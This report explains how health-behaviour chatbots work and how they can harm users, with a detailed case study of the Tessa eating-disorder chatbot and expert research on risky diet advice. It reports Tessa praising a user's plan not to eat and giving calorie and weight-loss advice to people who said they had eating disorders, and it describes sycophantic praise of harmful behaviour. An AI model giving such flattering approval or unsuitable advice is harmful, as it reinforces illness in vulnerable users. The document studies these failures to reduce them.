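# Chatbots for Health Behaviour Change and Wellbeing: How They Can Harm Users and How the Harm Can Be Reduced

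## What are these chatbots, and how do they try to change what people do?

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is software that a person talks or types to in ordinary language. People use chatbots to lose weight, take up exercise, stop smoking, drink less and feel better. Health researchers and companies have designed some chatbots for these purposes. Many more people seek the same help from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, which answer at any hour and cost little or nothing.

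Chatbots can also harm users by giving them ordinary health advice that is dangerous in their case, or by approving of behaviour that is hurting them. Researchers have studied both problems most closely in people with eating disorders, for whom asking for help with dieting can itself be a sign of illness.

### Scripted and generated replies

A rule-based chatbot chooses among replies that people wrote in advance. In the simplest design, the user taps buttons and the software follows a flow chart. More elaborate versions let the user type freely, sort each message into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "missed a workout" or "asks about breakfast", and send the reply stored for that category. Designers can read every possible reply before any user does. But a message that fits no category gets a stock answer, and a message put in the wrong category gets a reply written for a different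 kind of message. Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, partly blame such predefined dialogue for earlier digital health programmes' difficulty in adapting to people and keeping them involved.

A generative agent runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on vast amounts of text that writes each new reply word by word. Developers can steer it by training it further, which alters the model itself, or by giving it written instructions that it processes along with the conversation. Bak and colleagues used written instructions to build CounselLLM, a chatbot for people who are ambivalent about their diet. They gave an openly available model the role of a counsellor, along with counselling principles, dietary guidelines and some examples from real counselling sessions. A trained counsellor reviewed the role description beforehand, but nobody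 could review the replies in advance because the model writes them only after a user types something. Such instructions make a good reply more likely, but they don't determine exactly what the model will write.

Some chatbots are built for health coaching, while others are general-purpose assistants that people also ask for health advice. The developer of a purpose-built coach decides which habits it will address and what to ask a new user. Google sells one, the Google Health Coach, which runs on its Gemini models and starts with a conversation about the user's goals, daily routine, equipment and injuries. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant for a meal plan can get one without answering such questions. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) distinguishes health systems from general chatbots by their sustained conversation about health,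 their use of what people disclose, and their potential to shape real decisions. A general-purpose assistant that someone consults every evening about food and weight seems to meet all three criteria, even if its developer didn't intend it for health.

A chatbot's type can also change after release without its users knowing. This happened with Tessa, a chatbot designed to help prevent eating disorders. The charity that offered Tessa withdrew it in 2023.

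### How a chatbot tries to change a habit

Programmes to change people's habits are made up of defined components, which psychologists call behaviour change techniques. A standard catalogue, published by Susan Michie and colleagues in 2013, lists 93 of them, but health chatbots rely heavily on a few.

For someone who wants to walk more, goal setting turns "get fitter" into something they can check, such as a half-hour walk on four days a week. Self-monitoring means keeping a record of the walks. Feedback compares the record with the goal, for example by telling the person that they took three of the four walks, one more than last week. Praise adds approval, in the hope that the person will do it again. Any response that makes a behaviour more likely to recur is reinforcement, and praise is the form a chatbot can give most easily.

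The Google Health Coach combines several of these. It helps the user choose weekly targets, accepts logs by voice or photo (including photos of meals), and makes daily suggestions based on progress, readiness for exercise and the weather. General-purpose assistants are starting to do the same. An illustration in OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) shows the assistant recommending a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner, given the user's recent activity and a missed workout.

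The cycle of setting a target, recording behaviour, comparing the two and giving approval works just as well for a goal that a doctor would reject, unless somebody builds in a check on the goal itself.

Another approach starts from how ready the person is to change. The Transtheoretical Model, better known as the stages of change, divides the process into five. In precontemplation, people do not see a problem or resist the idea of changing. In contemplation, they see the problem and weigh the pros and cons of changing, often with mixed feelings. In preparation, they intend to start within the next month and take first steps. Action covers roughly the first six months of the new behaviour, and maintenance covers the time after that, when the main task is to avoid relapse. Help that suits one stage can be counterproductive at another. For example, a weekly training plan that is useful to someone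 in preparation may put off someone who has not decided to exercise.

Motivational interviewing is a counselling style for people who are undecided about change. The counsellor draws out the person's own reasons for change instead of telling them what to do. The main techniques are open-ended questions, affirmations of the person's strengths, reflections that restate what they have said, and summaries.

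Suppose a man types that he knows he should exercise but is worn out by the time he gets home. A directive reply would give him a beginner's programme. A reply in the style of motivational interviewing might combine a reflection with an open question: "You'd like to be more active, and by evening you're worn out. What has made it easier in the past?" He answers that he used to walk at lunchtime with a colleague, and slept better for it. The chatbot might then affirm what he did and leave the next decision to him: "So you found something that worked, and sleep is part of why it matters to you. What would one of those walks look like this week?"

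LLMs do not reliably behave like this by default. Bak and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models pushed people towards action too early, or fell back on generic and directive replies when users were unsure. They also note that LLMs tend to be highly agreeable, and for that reason they instructed CounselLLM to encourage people to reflect on the possible bad consequences of their habits. That instruction marks a difference between motivational interviewing and mere encouragement. A counsellor can affirm a person's effort while still exploring whether the behaviour serves them. A chatbot that simply cheers whatever the user reports has copied the warmth and left out the rest. (People who tried CounselLLM came away more inclined to change their diet at once, which is still some way short of eating differently.)

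### Eating disorders and disordered eating

An eating disorder is a diagnosable mental illness that affects eating and body image. People with anorexia nervosa eat less than their bodies need and typically fear gaining weight even when they are dangerously thin. People with bulimia nervosa repeatedly binge, losing control over their eating, and then try to compensate. People with binge eating disorder also binge but don't regularly try to compensate. These illnesses often begin in adolescence or early adulthood, and they affect men and women of every body size, so appearance is a poor guide to who is ill. They can damage the heart, the bones and much else in the body, and anorexia has one of the highest death rates of any mental illness. Disordered eating is a broader term for harmful eating behaviour that may not meet the criteria for a diagnosis, such as following rigid food rules or alternating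 between strict dieting and bingeing. Many people with an eating disorder are never diagnosed, and some see their restriction as an achievement. A seriously ill person may therefore ask a chatbot for diet help in the same words as anyone else.

### How many people ask

The most quoted figure, from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (7 January 2026), is that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. OpenAI based this on its own analysis of de-identified conversations. On 23 July it raised the number to more than 300 million, which Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* treats as growth since January. That is probably right, but the July announcement gives no method and refers to "health-related questions", so the two counts may not be exactly comparable. Neither announcement separates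 questions about diet, exercise or mood from those about laboratory results and doctors' appointments.

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. A fifth of US adults use chatbots for diet and fitness information and a tenth for emotional support or advice, according to the centre's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The centre's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 30% of adults under 30 use chatbots for diet and fitness, compared with 7% of those aged 65 and over. The adults most likely to use chatbots this way are thus close to the ages at which eating disorders tend to begin. The survey did not include teenagers.

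A second Pew survey, in June, found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight medical reasons. None of the eight was diet or fitness, so this figure leaves out people who only want a workout plan. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, also report that 18% of adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Of those who use chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and 48% found it somewhat helpful. These ratings are weak evidence of safety, because someone whose chatbot has just endorsed a harmful diet may well call the conversation helpful.

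Many people who use AI for health information ask about lifestyle, but these questions make up a much smaller share of health conversations. In a survey covered by HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information*, 59% of people who had recently used AI for health information had asked about nutrition or exercise, and 24% about mental health or emotional concerns. In *Health Check*, Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah analysed over half a million health conversations that people had with Microsoft's Copilot in January 2026, and found that lifestyle and fitness coaching made up only 9% of the queries. The two sources cover different groups, and the survey counts people while *Health Check* counts queries, so someone who asks about food once a month adds as much to the survey figure as someone who asks every day, but far less to the Copilot figure.

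Some of this use happens when no professional is available. Emotions and wellbeing accounted for 3.4% of Copilot's health queries during the day and 5.2% at night. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by volunteers in the United States. It found that about one in ten conversations was mainly about health, rising to one in eight around five and six in the morning.

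### The products of 2026

During 2026 the large technology companies began offering chatbot tools specifically for health. In January OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT, to a small group of early users. They could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health, MyFitnessPal and Weight Watchers, and the uses OpenAI suggested included getting advice on diet and workout routines. In the same month Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, mainly for hospitals, insurers and health companies, and also let paying US subscribers connect their own health records and fitness data to Claude.

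Amazon's Health AI explains test results, answers questions about symptoms and medications, and connects people with clinicians. It was first offered to members of One Medical, Amazon's clinic business. In March Amazon began extending it to customers of its website and app, free and without a Prime subscription, as Reuters' *Amazon launches healthcare AI assistant on its website, app* (2026) reported. Two days later Microsoft opened a waiting list for Copilot Health, which combines medical records with data from more than 50 kinds of wearable device. Microsoft's consumer products already answer over 50 million health questions a day, according to *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026).

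The Google Health Coach is the clearest example of a behaviour-change product among them. It left its preview on 19 May, after more than 500,000 users had given feedback, and comes with a subscription that costs $9.99 a month (Google, 2026). Apple followed in September with a new Health app in a test version of its iPhone software (Christoffel, 2026, *iOS 27.2 introduces Apple Health app overhaul, here's what's new*). According to MobileSyrup, the app adapts to the user's health metrics (2026, *Apple redesigns Health app with Siri AI at its core*).

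OpenAI's experience with its early users shows that health conversations are hard to keep separate from other ones. Among people who had access to ChatGPT's dedicated health space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it, for instance while somebody was planning meals. So when OpenAI opened the feature to US adults in July, it let ChatGPT draw on connected health information in any conversation, with the user's permission. A safeguard that worked only inside the health space would have missed most of the early users' health conversations.

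### Two harms that fact-checking can miss

Chatbots make plain factual errors about health, and some are grave. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the Lancet journal eClinicalMedicine, cites an independent test in which ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergency cases it was given. Some of these cases involved respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The test dates from the product's first months, and OpenAI has since changed the models behind it. A doctor can spot this kind of error from the conversation alone, because the case description contained the information needed for the right answer.

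Advice is wrong for the person when it would be sound for most people who ask but harms this user because of something particular to them, such as an illness, a medication, a pregnancy or a history of anorexia. For example, a suggestion to keep a food diary and cut down on snacks can be factually correct, yet it could harm someone who has had anorexia. Recognising the problem requires knowing the user's history, which they may not have mentioned. Connected health records help only in part. OpenAI warns that they may be incomplete or out of date, and they will not include an eating disorder that no doctor has diagnosed.

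A chatbot can reinforce harmful behaviour without giving advice. For example, a user might write that they trained again today despite an injury, and the chatbot might reply that this took real discipline. The reply makes no medical claim that could be checked, and it may even be true, but it praises training while injured and may encourage the user to do it again. The harm can also build up over weeks of exchanges that each look harmless. One source of such replies is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

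The categories overlap in practice. Liu and Liu point to case reports in which chatbots encouraged people to taper psychiatric medication abruptly or to discount professional advice. Coming off these drugs abruptly can cause withdrawal or relapse, so encouraging it is an error as general guidance. If the user had already planned to do it and the chatbot praised the plan, that is also reinforcement, and correcting the pharmacology would address only part of the problem.

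## What went wrong with the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa?

Tessa was a chatbot that delivered Body Positive, a scripted programme meant to prevent eating disorders in at-risk women aged 18 to 30. Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and other universities wrote the programme, and X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, ran the software. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, helped fund the research and put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Fifteen months later, Tessa gave weight-loss advice to people who tried it there, and NEDA took the chatbot down.

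### The programme and its trial

Body Positive grew out of Student Bodies, an online course based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that go with them. The course worked better when a human moderator gave feedback and encouragement, but hiring enough moderators for everyone at risk cost too much. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa as an attempt to automate part of the moderator's work. Tessa led users through an introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order, on subjects such as the thin ideal, the media, critical comments, exercise and bingeing. Users learned from the introduction that nobody was moderating in real time and that some replies might seem off.

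Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University, and her colleagues tested the programme in a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). They recruited 700 women who had screened as at high risk of an eating disorder. The medical news site MDedge reported that 352 got the chatbot and 348 went on a waiting list. The women's average age was 21, and the researchers followed them for six months.

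Concern about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations after three months and 0.19 after six, which is small by the usual convention. It means the average woman in the chatbot group did better than roughly 58% of the women on the waiting list. The groups did not differ in how much their belief in thinness as an ideal changed, or in depression or anxiety. Overall eating disorder symptoms fell more in the chatbot group at three months (by 0.29 standard deviations), but the difference was no longer statistically significant at six months.

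In the trial, the odds of staying free of an eating disorder were also 2.37 times as high in the chatbot group as on the waiting list at three months, and 2.13 times as high at six months (95% confidence interval at six months, 1.26 to 3.59). Odds ratios tend to make effects sound larger than they are. If 80% of the women on the waiting list had stayed well (a made-up figure), a ratio of 2.13 would mean that about 90% did so with the chatbot, and the interval would run from about 83% to 93%. That would still be a good result for a cheap text-message course. But comparing the chatbot with a waiting list tests only whether it is better than doing nothing. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who sat on NEDA's board and its research advisory council, told MDedge that the study's structure was "very preliminary" for this reason.

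The researchers excluded women who screened positive for an eating disorder, including milder forms that fell short of a full diagnosis, and gave them information about treatment instead. Chan and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 0.90 for anorexia but only 0.55 for purging disorder, so the screen would miss nearly half the people with purging disorder. Some women who were already ill may therefore have entered the trial, which was not designed to find out how Tessa affected them.

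### Praise that did not fit the answer

While developing Tessa, the researchers read what people wrote to it. Between September 2019 and May 2020, it received 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. Only 210 of them had completed the screening survey. The other 2,199 came through social media, so the researchers could not know how many were already ill.

The most common problem Chan and colleagues found was that users gave answers the script didn't cover. The team had written warm, general praise to keep users going, and Tessa sent it almost regardless of what they typed. When prompted to write about when they had felt best about their body, one user recalled being underweight and another said they had never felt good about their body at all. Tessa replied to both with "It is awesome that you can recognize a moment when you felt confident" and an offer to help them feel this way more often. Another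 user, prompted for a small healthy eating goal, answered with a plan not to eat, and Tessa replied with an invitation to pat themselves on the back for their hard work.

The team replaced most of the general praise with neutral wording. It also used a feature of X2AI's platform that classified messages as positive, negative or unsure, so that each category could get its own prewritten reply. If a user was asked about their good qualities and wrote that they hated themselves, Tessa would now reply that such qualities are sometimes hard to remember and suggest imagining what someone who knew them well would say.

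These changes removed the praise but did not always deal with the danger. The new reply to the user who planned not to eat thanked them for thinking about the question but, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, did not address the plan. Recognising that a message describes something dangerous is harder than getting the tone right, and Tessa did it poorly even with its crisis module, which reacted to keywords. When one user wrote, sensibly, that criticising herself in conversation was only "hurting myself", Tessa asked about suicidal thoughts. The exchange then looped until the user gave up and did not come back.

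Seven reviewers spent no more than 60 hours in total reviewing the transcripts over six months, plus eight one-hour meetings and an unrecorded amount of time putting the changes in place. That is a modest amount of time for a health programme. It allowed less than a second and a half for each of the over 150,000 messages, including Tessa's own, though many were stock lines that a reviewer could skip. The team had no written standard for what counted as a problem and did not check whether two reviewers would flag the same exchange. The team found only minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user comments from 10 March 2020 onwards.

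Chan and colleagues advised developers to keep reviewing transcripts even after a chatbot is finished, because any change can introduce new faults. In January 2020, for example, they added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID, which broke the command for stopping messages.

### From the trial to the charity's website

The journal published the trial online at the end of December 2021, and Tessa was on NEDA's website two months later. Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that she had never seen research put into practice so quickly.

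The sources disagree about whom NEDA meant Tessa to serve. Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge before the launch that NEDA had agreed to offer Tessa to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as to those at high risk. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), NEDA offered it to visitors at risk but not to people it deemed to have eating disorders. If MDedge is right, NEDA planned from the start to include people whom the researchers had excluded from the trial. In the Journal's account, the plan matched the evidence, but people with eating disorders still used Tessa. By May 2023, it was continuing to chat with people who told it they had an eating disorder.

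### The generative upgrade

Cass changed Tessa's software later in 2022. Michiel Rauws, Cass's founder and chief executive, described a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Tessa still offered the Body Positive course, but it could now also answer users' questions with text that no psychologist had written or read.

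Rauws maintains that the change was part of the contract with NEDA, which was not paying for the service. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, wrote that nobody had told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she described an arrangement with "zero opportunity for generative programming". None of these reports quotes the contract. Both accounts could be true if the contract gave Cass general permission to upgrade its platform and nobody explained what this upgrade would do.

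Cass seems to have been confused at first as well. Thompson told TheWrap that, according to Rauws, the company was still trying to work out how a "closed system" had delivered such content. Rauws confirmed the generative feature only afterwards. Fitzsimmons-Craft, who was no longer involved in Tessa's development, said in WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* that Tessa could not "go off the rails" because it had a limited set of possible replies. That was true of the version she had tested but not of the one on the website.

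NEDA and Cass had some warning. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity, got replies from Tessa that divided snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones and urged her to choose the healthy kind. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws told WYSU that it came from the prewritten script, not from generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If both are right, someone else added scripted content to a programme that experts had written and tested, which would be a separate lapse in control.

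Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA reported an answer that broke its guidelines, and that Cass traced it to the generative feature. Thompson did not know which incident he meant. If his account is accurate, somebody at NEDA had seen at least one bad generated answer months before the shutdown, but may not have known how the software produced it.

### The helpline and the weight-loss advice

NEDA had run a helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. On 31 March 2023, four days after helpline staff notified NEDA that their vote to unionise had been certified, the chair of its board told them that the charity would wind the helpline down, "with a transition to Tessa" expected around 1 June. NEDA denied that the union influenced the decision. Managers told WHYY that contacts had more than doubled since the pandemic began, that many callers were suicidal or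 in medical danger, and that volunteers without crisis training could not take responsibility for them. Some people were waiting 6 to 11 days for a reply.

Thompson later denied that Tessa was ever a replacement for the helpline, and said that NEDA's announcements had conflated two separate decisions. Fitzsimmons-Craft had also designed Tessa as a different service from the helpline. But anyone who went to NEDA's website for help in the last days of May would have found the helpline closing and Tessa still available. The callers whom NEDA considered too ill for its volunteers were very different from the women in the trial.

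NPR's coverage of the closure prompted people to try the chatbot, including Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating disorder field who had been ill for years herself. When she first asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, its reply mentioned healthy eating habits. She asked for details, and Tessa gave her a rate of weight loss to aim for and limits on how much to eat, and recommended calorie tracking and regular weighing. According to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023), when Maxwell mentioned a device for measuring body fat that she had used while she was ill, Tessa suggested where to buy one.

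The psychologist Alexis Conason then tested Tessa herself. She wrote that she had gained weight, hated her body and had an eating disorder, and Tessa still gave her standard calorie advice. This is the clearest recorded example of the problem because her message mentioned an eating disorder, which made the advice wrong.

NEDA first reacted publicly on Instagram, where its vice president for communications called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie" and then deleted the comments after Maxwell sent her the screenshots, according to Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Disables Chatbot for 'Harmful' Responses After Firing Human Staff* (2023). NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after receiving the screenshots.

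Thompson then told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600% and that "bad actors" had been trying to trick Tessa. Some testers may have done so, but Maxwell opened with a question that almost any visitor to the site might ask, and Conason's message resembled what her patients tell her.

Rauws told the Wall Street Journal that the generative feature drew only on authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers. The weight-loss advice came with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. Neither precaution prevented Tessa from giving advice that was unsuitable for people with eating disorders. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reports that doctors judged the recommended pace of weight loss generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but inappropriate for someone with a disorder such as anorexia,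 so the advice could easily have come from an authoritative source on ordinary weight loss.

### Three separate failures

Generative AI explains only part of what went wrong with Tessa, although *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025) treats the case as a warning for AI in mental health care.

When Tessa praised a user's memory of being underweight, it used a sentence that experts had written in advance, and the software worked as they had intended. A simple script can produce this error because it gives a fixed reply whatever the user says. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) treats such replies as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based, since it used an AI algorithm to detect the mood of a message. Tessa did use such an algorithm, and Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid, but the bad replies are poor evidence for this because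 the mood detector was part of the repair. Later eating-disorder chatbots, such as the one in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025), have gone back to scripts. This prevents invented diet advice, but a scripted chatbot can still give misplaced praise.

The upgrade was a different kind of failure, because after Cass added the generative feature, the trial of 700 women was evidence about a product that NEDA no longer offered. Sharp, Torous and West argue that results from a rule-based chatbot may not carry over to an AI one, and that even an AI chatbot's results may no longer hold after a software upgrade. A short test might have revealed the problem, since Maxwell found it in one 35-minute conversation. But someone would have had to know there was something new to test, which is why control over system changes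 matters as a safeguard.

The third failure was offering Tessa on a website about eating disorders, which was bound to attract people who already had one, when the trial had given no good evidence about such people. This would have been a failure even if Cass had never changed the software, and retesting the upgraded version on the same kind of participants would not have provided that evidence. The website's audience also made the upgrade more dangerous, because the same diet advice on a general fitness site would have reached fewer people who were ill.

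Two of Tessa's developers still favour specialised tools. In *From Skepticism to Support*, Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft (2025) argue that AI built by experts can help people at risk, whereas general-purpose AI often produces harmful content when prompts concern eating disorders. Tessa's trial supports the first claim. The chatbot's later history shows that the experts also need to know about any changes the operator makes to the software after they build it.

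### What is still unknown

Nobody has published a count of the users who received weight-loss advice. Cass found about 25 unhealthy messages among 25,000 exchanged over the holiday weekend at the end of May, or 0.1%, though the New York Times puts the total at 28,000. This percentage is a poor measure of risk because the total includes all sorts of messages, presumably including greetings, course material and failed replies. A count like Cass's would probably also miss failures to respond, and Gizmodo found that Tessa did not respond to statements such as "I hate my body". The share of people asking about food or weight who received harmful advice would be a more useful figure, and it could be many times higher than 0.1%. But many of that weekend's users were testers looking for faults, so the number of patients affected could be small.

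It is even harder to judge how Tessa behaved in the months before that weekend. The New York Times reported that more than 5,000 people had used it by then, while Thompson gave VentureBeat a figure of 5,289 and Vice one of 2,500. She told the Wall Street Journal that none of the 5,200 people who used it before the holiday weekend had complained, which is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots. The generative feature had been running for part of that period. It is unclear whether anyone was still reading transcripts regularly, and users who welcomed diet tips would have had no reason to complain.

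NEDA told Scripps News that it had found an underlying problem but did not say what it was, according to KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*. There is also no measurement of how the advice affected the people who read it. The closest evidence is from Joanna Kandel, chief executive of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, who told the New York Times that her charity's helpline had taken calls from people very upset by their conversations with Tessa. She did not say how many.

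## Why can ordinary health advice harm some of the people who get it?

Public health agencies write their advice for the average reader. In countries where many people weigh more than is good for them, most of that advice is to eat smaller portions, cut down on sugar and fat, and exercise more. This helps many readers and does most of the others no harm, but someone who already eats too little can take all of it as a reason to eat less. Brittany Matheson, a clinical assistant professor at Stanford University's medical school, gives the example of a doughnut, which is a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes. It could be the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia, because they are short of energy and recovery usually means eating foods they have learned to fear.

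Matheson's example comes from Winecoff and Klyman's *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025), a study of how generative AI could harm people prone to eating disorders. They presented it in April 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers.

### Seven kinds of risk

Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 people for 30 to 60 minutes each. Most were psychologists who treat or study eating disorders, among them Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led the trial of Tessa. The others included a psychiatrist, a dietitian, two analysts of online communities, and Sharon Maxwell, the consultant whose screenshots led NEDA to take Tessa down. The interviewers asked how patients use AI and which exchanges seemed dangerous. Winecoff labelled passages of the transcripts with known symptoms and risks, and added labels where the experts described something missing from the research literature. She and Klyman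 then grouped the labels into seven categories, and the experts commented on a draft. The table gives a mild example of each category.

| Risk category | Illustration |
|---|---|
| General advice on diet and health | A chart of the calories in common foods |
| Encouraging disordered behaviour | Help with a diet that the user says is making them faint |
| Supporting concealment of symptoms | Help with keeping relatives from noticing an illness |
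| Creating "thinspiration", content that holds up thinness as an ideal | A pair of before-and-after weight-loss pictures |
| Reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons | A score out of ten for the user's looks |
| Promoting excessive focus on the body | A relaxation exercise that directs attention to the stomach |
| Perpetuating narrow views of eating disorders | A story in which every patient is a thin, white teenage girl |

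Nearly anyone would recognise help with a dangerous diet, or with hiding an illness, as harmful. The other five categories include material that would seem ordinary in a magazine or a fitness app. Even the relaxation exercise, which looks the most innocent, can carry a risk. Matheson cautioned the developers of a digital tool for patients against prompts that mentioned the stomach, thighs or legs, because people with eating disorders may already be preoccupied with those parts of their bodies.

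The list records what experts consider plausible. Winecoff and Klyman did not measure how often chatbots give such replies or whether the replies have made anyone ill. They first recruited experts from among their own contacts. Some of the experts knew little about AI, so the interviewers discussed more familiar technology with them, such as social media. Parts of the list may therefore reflect what clinicians have seen with technology that works differently from chatbots. The researchers interviewed professionals instead of patients, partly because talking about upsetting chatbot conversations could have hurt the patients.

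Real replies provide some support for the first category. *Generative AI for eating disorders* (Yim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated answers with answers people had given in online eating disorder communities. Its clinical review found that some of the AI answers overgeneralised health advice or failed to respond to emotional cues and context.

### From a plain question to a rule

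Suppose a 19-year-old woman in treatment for anorexia asks a chatbot how much women her age should eat. She doesn't mention the treatment, perhaps because she is ashamed of it or hopes for an answer that contradicts her dietitian. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) note that people with eating disorders often under-report their symptoms, and that some want approval for their behaviour and try to sabotage their own recovery. A user may even lie to the chatbot, for example by pretending to ask for a friend.

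A clinician who heard the young woman's question could also consider her weight, medical history and tone of voice. The chatbot has only the sentence she typed, unless she has connected her health records or mentioned her illness in an earlier conversation that it can access.

So the chatbot answers the question as she put it and gives the average for women of her age. That figure may be accurate, but someone who is regaining lost weight usually needs more than the average. The clinical psychologist Patrisia Nikolaou told Winecoff and Klyman that energy needs depend on a person's age, activity and health.

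The harm from the figure depends on how the young woman interprets it. Cheri Levinson, who directs an eating disorder research centre at the University of Louisville, says that people with these illnesses often think in black and white, which makes it hard for them to question advice that sounds authoritative. Another psychologist in the study said that people with anorexia may treat even a description of a "normal" diet or exercise routine as a set of rules. Because the figure is lower than the one in her meal plan, the young woman may conclude that her dietitian is overfeeding her.

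Even if the reply ended by advising the user to consult a doctor, the user would still have the figure. Winecoff and Klyman warn that people with eating disorders may not interpret disclaimers as developers intend. Patients also do not reliably challenge a chatbot's mistakes. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025) describes a ten-day study of 26 patients who used a chatbot made for eating disorders. The chatbot gave many inappropriate or incorrect replies, and none of the patients questioned them.

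The same commentary blames chatbots' training data, which mixes good science with forum posts and advertising from the diet industry. That reasonably explains bad diet advice, but cleaner data would not have helped the young woman, because the answer she got was correct. Christine Peat, who founded a national centre of excellence for eating disorders in the United States, told Winecoff and Klyman that even guidance from an official health body carries this risk, because there is no way to know whether the person asking has an eating disorder.

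Health advice may quickly lead to illness in teenagers. Nandini Datta, a clinical instructor at Stanford, told Winecoff and Klyman that casual dieting or a sudden change in exercise can quickly turn into extreme restriction in children and adolescents. Asking the chatbot further questions can add to the harm, especially if it adapts its answers to what the user wants to hear.

### How a clinician answers

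Patients with eating disorders often ask clinicians about calories too. Savannah Erwin, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, described what a clinician might do when a patient demands to know why she needs so many calories. Explaining the arithmetic would mean arguing against the patient's disordered thinking, which clinicians try to avoid. Instead the clinician might say, "It sounds like you're feeling uncertain about how to nourish yourself," and ask what nourishing herself means to her. This reply gives the patient no number to fix on or dispute, and it gives her a chance to talk about the fear behind the question.

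Emily Hemendinger, a therapist and one of the researchers behind *Food Noise & False Safety*, handles questions about appearance in a similar way. In Hastings' *What Are the Dangers Around AI and Body Image?* (2025), she says she tells patients she won't comment on how they look. She advises relatives to respond to what the person is feeling instead of insisting that they look fine. She thinks reassurance from chatbots brings short-term relief, and that people need more and more of it to get the same effect.

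Chatbots can't answer everyone this way. A hiker who asked how much food to pack would reasonably be annoyed to be asked what nourishment meant to him. Erwin's clinician can leave the literal question unanswered because she already knows that her patient is ill. A chatbot that treated every question about food as a symptom would fail the many people who only want to plan their meals.

### Missing information and missed signals

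Chatbots can recognise eating disorders well when someone gives them the facts and asks what is wrong. In *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026), researchers gave ChatGPT-5.4 a written description of a person with a restrictive eating disorder and varied only the person's weight. ChatGPT identified a definite or possible eating disorder in all its answers when the person's weight was low or average, and in 90% when it was higher. In the published clinician answers used for comparison, the figures were 47% for low weight, 21% for average weight and 16% for higher weight. Gemini and Claude models performed similarly to ChatGPT.

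This suggests that a lack of knowledge about eating disorders isn't the main reason for harmful diet advice. But the test made recognition easy, since each text contained the relevant symptoms and was followed by a question about the problem. Someone who wants a diet plan supplies fewer facts and doesn't ask for a diagnosis.

*Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how information about the user changes a model's replies. The researchers put 97 questions posted on an online eating disorder forum to three openly available models, Gemma, GLM and Qwen. Each model got every question once on its own and 16 more times with a short invented profile in front of it. The profiles varied in gender, race and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height), and 70% also mentioned an eating disorder. Because the question stayed the same, the researchers could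 attribute differences between the replies to the profiles.

A fourth model, Claude, graded the risk of each reply in all seven of Winecoff and Klyman's categories. A reply earned two points for low risk in a category, one for medium and none for high, and its score was the total as a percentage of the maximum of 14. High-risk grades were about twice as common when the models saw only the question. When the profile mentioned an eating disorder, the average score rose by 10 to 14 percentage points, even though the grading instructions were stricter for users who had revealed a vulnerability.

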